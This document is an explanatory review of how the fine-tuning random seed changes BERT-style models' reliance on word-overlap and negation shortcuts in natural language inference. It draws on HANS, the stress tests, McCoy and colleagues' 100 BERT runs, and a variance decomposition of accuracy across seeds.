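# How the random seed of fine-tuning changes shortcut reliance in language models trained for natural language inference

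## Inference heuristics, the tests for them, and what a random seed changes

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. Researchers use the task as a benchmark for language understanding because solving it in general requires working out what both sentences mean. On a given dataset, however, a system can often score well with a surface rule that happens to give the right label on most examples. Such a rule is called a heuristic, or shortcut.

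How heavily a language model relies on shortcuts depends partly on chance. Training involves random choices, which programmers control with a number called the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) that copies of a model that differ only in the seed can score almost the same on ordinary test data but very differently on tests that expose shortcuts. Most experiments on this effect date from 2019 to 2022 and use BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, or closely related models. These models have 110 million to about 360 million parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights).

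### The task and its training data

Nearly all of these models learned the task from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It holds about 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. McCoy and colleagues reprint one pair for each label:

- Entailment: "Finally she turned back to him." / "She turned to him."
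- Contradiction: "You outwitted me." / "You have never outwitted me."
- Neutral: "okay well i live in Carrollton" / "I have a house in Carrollton."

The premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls, but the training set covers only five. Williams and colleagues therefore supplied matched test data from those five genres and mismatched test data from the other five. In-distribution accuracy means accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. In practice, this is usually the matched development set, because the test labels are not public.

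For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. This procedure gives each label about a third of the data, but it also leaves traces of how the workers wrote the hypotheses.

### Why two cues pay off

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for those traces by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 53.9% of the matched MNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. They attribute this to workers saving effort with stock tricks, such as negating the premise to write a false sentence or deleting some of its words to write a true one. The pairs above show both tricks. "She turned to him" uses only words from the premise, and the contradiction negates the premise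 with *never*.

The negation cue is common and moderately reliable. Gururangan and colleagues found that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are strong indicators of contradiction. Williams and colleagues, counting negation more broadly, found it in 31% of the MNLI development pairs, and 48% of those pairs are labeled contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs used in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) combine one of the four words with the label entailment.

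Full word overlap is rare in the MNLI training set, but it predicts the label well. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the training pairs whose hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise. The label is entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so predicting entailment for these pairs is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care", and a model can account for those through negation while keeping the overlap rule. That leaves 128 counterexamples, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" / "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

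During training, 128 pairs out of 392,702 have very little effect on a model's weights. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. If exceptions are as frequent in the matched development set, its 10,000 pairs contain about seven. In-distribution accuracy therefore hardly distinguishes a model that follows the overlap rule from one that attends to word order.

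### HANS

To tell such models apart, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set of 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs that tests for three heuristics. A model using the lexical-overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made only of words from the premise. The subsequence heuristic applies only when the hypothesis is a contiguous part of the premise, and the constituent heuristic only when it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

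| Heuristic | MNLI pairs for / against | Heuristic gives the right label | Heuristic gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 / 261 | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | 1,274 / 72 | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
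| Constituent | 1,004 / 58 | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept. → The artist slept. |

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one, thirty subcases in all, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The pairs in a subcase share their grammar and differ mostly in vocabulary. The team also ruled out some other explanations for failure. They chose the words so that a model could not infer the label from an absurd hypothesis, such as one about books reading students, and they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the test requires. They also kept the categories separate, so that no lexical-overlap hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of its premise.

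The part of HANS that matters most for the study of seeds is the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, 5,000 pairs on which the lexical-overlap heuristic is always wrong. It has five subcases:

- Subject-object swap: The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators.
- Prepositional phrase: The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager.
- Relative clause: The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists.
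- Conjunction: The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists.
- Passive: The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers.

HANS has two labels where MNLI has three. McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into non-entailment because the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, "The judge helped the actor" doesn't establish whether the actor helped the judge, so the pair is strictly neutral, but a reader would normally infer that he did not, which makes it a contradiction. A model trained on MNLI still produces three scores, so the evaluator takes its highest-scoring label and converts contradiction or neutral to non-entailment. Adding the contradiction and neutral scores together first made little difference, because the models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label.

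A model that always applies the heuristics answers "entailment" for all 30,000 pairs in HANS, because every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. It gets all 15,000 entailed pairs right and all 15,000 non-entailed pairs wrong, so its overall accuracy is 50%, which is what random guessing would be expected to score.

| Who answers | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
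| A model that always applies the heuristics | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| BERT, as McCoy and colleagues tested it | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| Crowdworkers, on a sample | 75% | 77% | 76% |

The BERT row averages the published scores for the three heuristics. The same model scored 84% on MNLI. Crowdworkers found the sentences harder than MNLI's, but their mistakes were evenly split between the entailed and non-entailed halves, which suggests that the heuristics did not mislead them. Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT's few correct answers on the non-entailed half were concentrated in certain subcases. It got 39% of the conjunction pairs right and none of the subject-object swaps. BERT seems able to learn these cases, because it scored about 100% on every part of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data.

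A single HANS average is also a poor summary because it can hide large changes on one subset. The non-entailed lexical-overlap subset makes up a sixth of the data, so a model that improves by 30 points there, with everything else unchanged, gains only 5 points overall.

### The stress tests

HANS does not test the negation cue. For that there is a collection of stress tests by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They began with the MNLI errors of a strong model of the time and attributed 29% of a sample to word overlap and 13% to negation words. They then altered the MNLI development pairs by attaching a statement that is true in all circumstances. If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails that hypothesis "and" a tautology, and the same reasoning preserves contradiction and neutral, so every pair keeps its original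 label. Three tests use the trick:

- The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- The length-mismatch test adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise.

The altered sentences are odd, but people can still label them. On samples of the altered pairs, human labels matched the original ones 91% of the time for word overlap and 85% for length mismatch. The task still has three labels, so chance is 33%. The collection also includes tests of antonyms, numerical reasoning and spelling errors, which do not target either cue directly.

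HANS presents full overlap between premise and hypothesis and checks whether a model wrongly answers "entailment". The word-overlap stress test, despite its name, lowers the overlap, so a model that associates entailment with overlap answers "neutral" more often. For one baseline network, Naik and colleagues found that wrong "neutral" answers rose from 38.5% of all errors on the ordinary matched data to 83.2% on the word-overlap test. A model could therefore do badly on one test and well on the other.

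The negation test is even harder to interpret, because a low score does not by itself establish that a model has learned to associate negation with contradiction. Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average across the six models that Naik and colleagues tested, but the models gave more wrong answers of "neutral" and no more of "contradiction". Naik and colleagues' explanation is that the added phrase brings in several new words besides *not*, and the resulting loss of word overlap affects the models more than the negation does.

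### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the seed

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia and predicts a selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). It also predicts whether one passage follows another in the original text. Fine-tuning then starts from the weights saved at the end of pretraining, called a checkpoint, and continues training on labelled examples of one task.

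For NLI, premise and hypothesis enter the network as one sequence with a special marker in front. At the marker's position the network produces a vector C of H numbers. A new classifier layer, a table W with one row of H weights for each of the K labels, turns C into K scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

With three labels and H = 768, the classifier has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, compared with 110 million pretrained ones. It is the only part trained from scratch, but fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data in batches of 32 pairs, or about 36,800 updates for MNLI.

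BERT comes in a base size (12 layers, 110 million parameters) and a large size (24 layers, hidden size 1,024, 340 million parameters). On matched MNLI test data, the base model scored 84.6% and the large one 86.7%. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed the pretraining. They trained longer, in bigger batches and on roughly ten times as much text, chose new words to mask each time a sentence appeared, and dropped the next-sentence prediction task. RoBERTa's larger vocabulary adds about 15 million parameters to the base size and 20 million to the large one. *XLNet* (2019) introduced a model that learns by predicting words one at a time from those already revealed, instead of filling in masked words. Its largest version is similar in size to BERT's, according to *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Language Models on Extractive Question Answering*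 (2021). Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) later tested all three models in both sizes in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*.

One complete fine-tuning from a checkpoint with one seed is a run. In their 100 runs of BERT, McCoy and colleagues followed Devlin and colleagues and let two things vary:

- the starting weights of the classifier layer, which are random numbers;
- the order in which the training pairs arrive.

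Dropout, which neither paper lists, is ordinarily a third source of randomness when fine-tuning BERT. It switches off a random tenth of the network's internal signals at each step, and these random draws also differ between runs unless the programmer fixes them separately.

Everything else stays the same from run to run: the pretrained weights, the training pairs and their labels, the architecture, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes. Pretraining also involves random choices, including the network's initial weights and which words are hidden, but the fine-tuning seed does not affect them. Repeating pretraining takes far more computation than repeating fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues needed four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips to pretrain the base model, but any of their fine-tuning results can be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

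## One hundred BERT models trained alike

Because a fine-tuning run takes little compute, McCoy and colleagues could repeat one 100 times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training pairs. They started every run from bert-base-uncased, the base-size BERT that ignores capitalization, and trained it for three passes (epochs) over MNLI. They tested each model on HANS and on the 9,815 pairs of MNLI's matched development set, and released the weights of all 100 models for other researchers to study.

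### Agreement on MNLI

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set, a range of 1.2 percentage points, or about 118 pairs.

On average, any two models also gave the same label to 93.1% of individual pairs. If two models were each right 84% of the time but made their mistakes independently, they would agree on at most 73% (0.84² + 0.16²). The published figures imply that at least three quarters of one model's errors are also errors of the other.

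All 100 models classified the same 6,526 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly, which together make up 72% of the set. The 526 shared failures are about a third of the errors in a typical run. Some of these pairs have doubtful labels. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as how long a forearm is. A few have high word overlap without entailment. In one such premise, a man named Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. McCoy and colleagues take the failures on these high-overlap pairs as further evidence that the models rely on lexical overlap.

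That leaves 2,763 pairs on which at least one model differed from the others. Any two models disagree on roughly 680 pairs, but their scores differ by at most 118 pairs because most of the disagreements cancel out.

### The spread on HANS

| Test set | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 84% | 85% | 84% | 0 |
| HANS, entailed: lexical overlap | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
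| HANS, entailed: subsequence | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| HANS, entailed: constituent | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| HANS, non-entailed: lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| HANS, non-entailed: subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS, non-entailed: constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The last column gives the between-run standard deviation, which is the spread of a score across runs that differ only in their seed, in percentage points rounded to whole numbers. It is 12 points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, compared with less than half a point on MNLI. On that subset, the worst model got one pair in twenty right, and the best got slightly more than half. The average over all of HANS, covered in the next section, varies much less.

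The subset's five subcases differ greatly. The last column below gives the scores of an earlier BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested when they introduced HANS.

| Non-entailed lexical-overlap subcase | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation | Earlier BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 | 0% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 | 25% |
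| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 | 18% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 | 39% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 | 0% |

Scores on these five subcases rise and fall together across models. The subcases are equal in size, so a model's score on the subset is the average of its five subcase scores. The standard deviation of that average is 12 points. It would be about 6 if the subcase scores varied independently and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The best of the 100 models averaged 55%, close to the 57% that a model with the top score on every subcase would have averaged. The seed therefore seems to change how much a model relies on word overlap in general, with little separate effect on each construction.

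The seed also matters outside this subset. In one subcase of the constituent heuristic, the premise is a sentence such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and the hypothesis is "The senators ran". Accuracy on this subcase ranged from 14% to 70% across runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Accuracy on the constituent category as a whole varies less because it is close to zero on several other subcases in every run.

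### Why some subcases show no spread

Accuracy on subject-object swaps has one of the widest ranges across runs in HANS, while accuracy on passives barely varies. The difference probably depends on the margin between label scores. A model gets a non-entailed pair right only if "contradiction" or "neutral" outscores "entailment", and a different seed shifts these scores a little. If the margin is wide in either direction, the shift doesn't change the answer, so every run gets the pair right or every run gets it wrong. Accuracy varies only where the margin is small enough for some seeds to reverse it. This is an inference from the pattern, because McCoy and colleagues published accuracies and not margins.

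When the hypothesis correctly restates a passive premise, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors", each of the 100 models scored 99% or 100%. When the hypothesis reverses the roles, no model scored above 4%. All the models answered "entailment" to nearly every passive pair, whether or not it was correct, so the high scores on the first template are not evidence that BERT understands passives.

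A score close to zero or 100% also has little room to vary. If the mean across runs is a fraction m, the standard deviation can be at most the square root of m(1 − m). That limit is 10 points for passives, whose mean is 1%, and 39 points for swaps, whose mean is 19%. The observed standard deviations, 1 and 17 points, are well below these limits, so the low mean alone doesn't explain why scores on passives vary so little.

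A follow-up experiment suggests why the margin might be wide for passives and narrow for swaps. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used the 100 runs as their baseline and added new pairs to the MNLI training data. They made each pair by exchanging the subject and object of a sentence, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was followed by "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label neutral. With 1,215 such pairs, about 0.3% of the training set, mean accuracy on swaps rose from 19% to 100%. It also rose on constructions absent from the new pairs, from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses, but reached only 13% for passives.

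Min and colleagues conclude that pretrained BERT already encodes much of the relevant syntax, but that MNLI contains too few examples showing that the task requires it. They suggest that the pretrained representations of passives may be inadequate. That would explain the difference in spread, since the seed can determine whether BERT uses information it has when the training data contain little evidence about whether to use it, but no seed helps when the information is missing or hard to use. BERT can still learn passives from enough examples, as the earlier training on HANS-like pairs showed.

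### Two runs, two conclusions

Suppose two researchers each fine-tune BERT once, with different seeds, to find out whether it can tell who did what to whom. Both models score about 84% on MNLI. The researchers then test them on the 1,000 subject-object swaps, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor".

The first researcher happens to get the lowest-scoring of the 100 models, which labels every swap "entailment" and scores 0%. She concludes that BERT treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, at least after training on MNLI. The second researcher gets the highest-scoring model, which labels 66% of the swaps correctly. He concludes that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects most of the time, and that MNLI is good enough to teach it this. Both report their results accurately but mistake a property of one run for a property of BERT.

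Those are the extremes, but ordinary pairs of runs also differ widely. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between two randomly drawn runs is √2 times the standard deviation. For swaps, this is about 24 points, which is larger than the mean score of 19%.

The HANS paper offers a real case of reading a single run. Its BERT model scored 0% on swaps, and McCoy and colleagues set that result against other evidence that BERT can identify the subject of a sentence. They concluded that BERT probably had the necessary information but that MNLI had not made clear how to apply it. The 100 runs show which parts of their reading depended on the seed:

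- The score of 0% did. The average run gets about a fifth of the swaps right, and some get more than half.
- The conclusion about MNLI holds up, and the spread strengthens it. If the data clearly showed that word order matters, the seed would have less influence over whether a model uses it.
- The ranking of the subcases also holds up. Conjunctions were the easiest for the earlier model, followed by prepositional phrases, relative clauses and then swaps and passives, and the 100-run means fall in the same order.
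- So does BERT's lead over the three older networks in the HANS paper, which had no comparable pretraining. Those networks averaged 1% to 2% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap subset, and the worst of the 100 BERT models scored 5%. How much the older networks vary between runs is unknown.

### Earlier results on artificial tasks

McCoy and colleagues cite three studies from 2018 that found the same pattern in small networks trained from scratch. In one of them, *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian trained 50 networks with different seeds to replace each symbol in a sequence with a group of symbols from a matching set. The training sequences had 5 to 10 symbols and no repeats. On new sequences of the same kind, every network scored between 99.73% and 99.88%. On sequences of 11 to 15 symbols, scores ranged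 from 0.15% to 97.60%.

Across the 50 networks, scores on two kinds of unfamiliar input, long sequences and sequences with repeated symbols, had a correlation of −0.71. The network with the best score on long sequences had the worst score on sequences with repeated symbols, 45.70%. In the BERT runs, by contrast, the subcases improve together.

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit the training examples equally well: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results only for sentences such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle", and the researchers withheld the questions formed from such sentences from training. They trained 100 networks for each combination of six architectures and two artificial versions of English.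 Accuracy on the withheld questions often varied considerably between networks with the same architecture. Most LSTMs with attention scored low, but one was nearly perfect.

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 networks to look up entries in tables and to chain two lookups (McCoy and colleagues give the number as 5,000). About 2% of the networks scored above 80% on chained lookups they had not seen. The researchers then retrained 1,000 times from the starting weights of one of the most successful networks, and 1,000 times from those of one of the least successful. Networks trained from the good starting weights succeeded no more often than those trained from the bad ones. Liška and colleagues concluded that the random order of the training tasks decided the outcome.

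All three teams designed artificial tasks whose training data left out the cases that would have made them unambiguous. The BERT experiment extends the finding to natural text that nobody designed to be ambiguous. It also shows that the effect persists when runs start from the same pretrained checkpoint and differ initially only in their classifier weights.

### The local-minima explanation

McCoy and colleagues attribute the spread to the shape of the loss surface. The loss measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct labels, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss surface is like a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill in small steps and settles near a local minimum, a point where any small change to the weights raises the loss.

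McCoy and colleagues conjecture that this landscape has many local minima that are equally attractive to BERT, some belonging to models that follow shortcuts and others to models that use more syntax. This is plausible because MNLI contains few counterexamples to the overlap rule. Inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, would otherwise decide between these minima, but the paper describes neural networks as having little of it. On this account, the choice of minimum is close to arbitrary and depends on the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples.

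The experiment tests only part of the last step in this argument. It shows that changing the starting weights and the order of the training examples together produces models that match on MNLI and differ on HANS. Because both changed in every run, the results can't show how much each contributes. The retraining experiment by Liška and colleagues points to order, but their networks were small and had no pretraining.

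McCoy and colleagues did not measure the loss surface. The same accuracies could arise if all 100 models lay in one wide, flat valley, with some parts favoring word overlap more than others. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined the surface between these same models, and a later section covers its results.

"Equally attractive" is also too strong a description, because the runs did not spread evenly over the possible solutions. The average model got 28% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right, no model did much better than random guessing, and none handled passives. If as few as 3% of runs produced a model that could handle passives, 100 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one. So fine-tuning BERT on MNLI strongly favors some solutions, and the seed determines which of the remaining solutions a run reaches.

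McCoy and colleagues also speculate that the models might vary even more if each were pretrained separately. Later researchers tested this, and another section covers their results.

### Human learners and two remedies

Children hear very different sentences as they grow up but end up with similar grammars. McCoy and colleagues, citing the linguist Noam Chomsky, contrast this with copies of BERT that were trained on the same examples but generalized differently. They suggest that making models more consistent would make them more like people.

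This comparison rests on linguistic theory, because the experiment had no human participants. The human results on HANS don't measure agreement between people either, and some come from a group that McCoy and colleagues had filtered, discarding 105 of the 200 crowdworkers for failing simple control questions. The remaining crowdworkers avoided BERT's particular failure, but people make systematic mistakes with some sentences of the kinds HANS uses. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin.

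McCoy and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the spread but test neither in their experiment. One is to use models with stronger inductive biases, which would favor some minima over others. The evidence for this from the question-formation study is mixed. Of its six architectures, only the GRU with attention, another kind of recurrent network, strongly preferred the correct rule, and its accuracy still varied with the starting weights. The same network without attention was very consistent but followed the wrong rule nearly 100% of the time, so a strong bias can reduce the spread without leading models to the correct rule.

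Their other proposal is to train on data that represent a wider range of linguistic phenomena, so that fewer minima fail to capture them. The swapped pairs that Min and colleagues added to MNLI are a small test of this idea. Across 15 runs, mean accuracy on subject-object swaps rounded to 100%, so every model must have scored above 92%. The 100 models trained without the added pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. However, adding the pairs reduced accuracy from 96% to 77% on the lexical-overlap subcases where the heuristic is right, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

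## Ten seeds for each of eight models, and why test examples change together

The 100 BERT runs cover one model and one challenge set. Zhou and colleagues trained eight models ten times each, changing only the seed, and scored every run on fifteen NLI test sets. They then worked out why the seed strongly affects accuracy on some of these sets but barely affects it on others.

### Eight models on fifteen test sets

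Six of the models are the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The other two are ESIM, a recurrent network from before BERT, and a version of ESIM that uses word representations from ELMo, an early pretrained language model. All eight were trained on MNLI and the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) combined. SNLI is older than MNLI, has the same three labels, and uses photo captions as premises.

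Three of the test sets are the ordinary development sets for MNLI (matched and mismatched) and SNLI. The other twelve are challenge sets, including HANS and six stress tests by Naik and colleagues. Runs of the same model scored almost the same on the ordinary sets, but the best and worst runs differed by about 4 points on HANS and about 10 points on the stress test for numerical reasoning.

A raw standard deviation is hard to compare across test sets of different sizes. If a model's answers to different examples varied independently from run to run, the standard deviation of its accuracy would shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so a larger set would look steadier for that reason alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore rescaled each standard deviation (SD) and divided it by the same model's value on matched MNLI:

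normalised deviation = (SD on test set ÷ SD on MNLI) × √(size of test set ÷ size of MNLI)

For BERT-base, the standard deviation across seeds is 1.51 points on HANS and 0.24 on MNLI, a ratio of 6.3. HANS has about three times as many examples as MNLI, and multiplying 6.3 by the square root of that size ratio gives a normalised deviation of 11. The normalised deviation for MNLI is always 1.

| Model | HANS | Negation | Word overlap | Numerical reasoning |
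|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 4.6 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 8.4 |
| BERT-base | 11.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 15.4 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 25.8 |
| XLNet-base | 6.6 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| BERT-large | 18.5 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 10.3 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| XLNet-large | 10.7 | 16.2 | 11.8 | 15.9 |

Models other than BERT are unstable too. Every model varied more across seeds on the negation, word-overlap and numerical tests than on MNLI, and all but ESIM also varied more on HANS. ESIM varied little on HANS because its runs all failed in the same way. They averaged 49.9%, which is what a model gets by answering "entailment" every time, and always giving that answer produces the same score with every seed.

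The ratios are less useful for ranking models, because the MNLI deviation in the denominator is small and comes from only ten runs. ESIM and ESIM with ELMo have similar deviations on the word-overlap test, 1.47 and 1.63 points, but their ratios differ by a factor of three because the MNLI deviation happened to be 0.32 points for ESIM and 0.11 for ESIM with ELMo.

Some challenge sets are nearly as stable as MNLI. Normalised deviations range from 0.7 to 2.5 on SNLI-hard, which keeps only the SNLI pairs that a model cannot label from annotation artifacts, and from 1.0 to 2.4 on a set of quantity questions taken from real text.

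### Swings during training

Zhou and colleagues saved each run's weights every 500 updates, which gave them 117 intermediate checkpoints. Accuracy followed a smooth curve on MNLI and SNLI but fluctuated throughout training on HANS and the numerical test. On the numerical test, it could differ widely between two neighbouring checkpoints. Part of the difference between final scores may therefore depend on where in a fluctuation each run stopped.

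They also checked whether the challenge-set scores rose and fell with the ordinary ones. For each run, they ranked the checkpoints by accuracy on each of two test sets, computed the correlation between the two rankings, and averaged it over the ten seeds. The correlation was above 0.95 among the three ordinary sets. It was low for most pairs involving a challenge set, especially the word-overlap or numerical test paired with MNLI or SNLI.

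Researchers commonly keep the checkpoint with the best score on ordinary validation data and then report its score on a challenge set. Because the correlation is weak, the first score is a poor guide to the second. But the correlation describes checkpoints within a run, so it doesn't show whether the seeds with the best final MNLI scores also have the best final challenge scores.

### Splitting the variance in two

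Accuracy could jump between runs because each answer is unstable on its own or because many answers change at the same time. Zhou and colleagues separated these two causes with a standard identity from probability theory.

Take a fixed test set of N examples and let the seed vary. For example *i*, let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels it correctly and 0 if not. A run's accuracy is the average of these values:

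Acc = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

Dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N², so

Var(Acc) = Var(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N²

The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. A term's covariance with itself is its variance, and each pair of different examples appears twice, once in each order. This gives

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

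The first term is the independent variance, the part that would remain if the outcomes on different examples were independent. The second is the inter-example covariance. It is positive when runs that get one example right also tend to get others right, and negative when runs that get some examples right tend to get others wrong.

Suppose a test set has two examples, and half of all runs get each one right. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of accuracy across runs is 0.125. If the same runs get both right, accuracy is always 0% or 100%, and the variance doubles to 0.25. If every run gets exactly one right, accuracy is always 50% and the variance is zero, even though each answer varies as much across runs as before.

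*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), a later study of fine-tuned language models, opens with a similar case in which two seeds both give 60% accuracy but their predictions overlap on only 20% of the examples.

If a fraction p of runs gets an example right, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. With 30,000 examples, independent variation can therefore produce a standard deviation of at most 0.29 points. BERT-base's standard deviation on HANS is 1.51 points, so most of its variance must come from covariance between examples.

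### How many independent examples a test set is worth

The table below gives the square roots of the terms for BERT-base, in percentage points, as Zhou and colleagues published them. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the number of independent examples, with the same average variance per example, that would produce the same spread between runs. It equals the actual number of examples times the independent variance, divided by the total variance.

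| Test set | Examples | Total | Independent | Covariance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | about 5,500 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | about 130 |
| Negation | 9,815 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 | about 670 |
| Word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | about 440 |
| Length mismatch | 9,815 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.28 | about 2,500 |
| Numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | about 60 |

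For HANS, the calculation is 30,000 × (0.10 ÷ 1.51)², or about 130. Its 30,000 pairs therefore produce as much between-run noise as roughly 130 independent pairs would, and the 9,815 negation pairs produce as much as roughly 670 would.

These figures are sensitive to rounding. An independent term published as 0.10 could be anything from 0.095 to 0.105, which puts the HANS figure between about 120 and 150. The small number of runs matters more than rounding. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from ten runs means the HANS figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 280, which is still less than a hundredth of the nominal size.

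This requires an average correlation of only about 0.8% between the outcomes of two HANS examples. HANS contains about 450 million pairs of examples, and small covariances of the same sign add up.

Expressing each independent term as a variance and multiplying it by the number of examples gives the average variance of a single answer, which is about 0.030 on HANS and 0.032 on MNLI. Runs therefore disagree about a typical HANS pair no more than about a typical MNLI pair. Most of the changes cancel out on MNLI but go in the same direction on HANS.

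Zhou and colleagues' independent term for MNLI, 0.18 points, is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs. Two of those runs disagree on 6.9% of the development pairs on average. The average variance of a single answer can be at most half of that, so the independent term can be at most 0.19 points.

The design effect is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance under independence. Leslie Kish introduced it for surveys that sample whole neighbourhoods, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to text classifiers tested on several texts by each author. If clusters have equal size B and a correlation ρ within each cluster, the design effect is about 1 + ρ(B − 1). Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective number of examples.

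In language model evaluation, the same sum usually describes a different kind of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and asks how much a fixed model's score would change with other questions. If the questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, his formula adds the covariances within each group. When scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. On a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction tripled the standard error.

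*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark generated from symbolic rules, has a design effect of about 40. Its effective number of questions is between 127 and 133 for each of 30 recent models, and three of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, are not statistically separable on it. The similarity to the HANS figure is a coincidence, because the DiagnosticIQ calculation concerns the choice of questions and involves no retraining.

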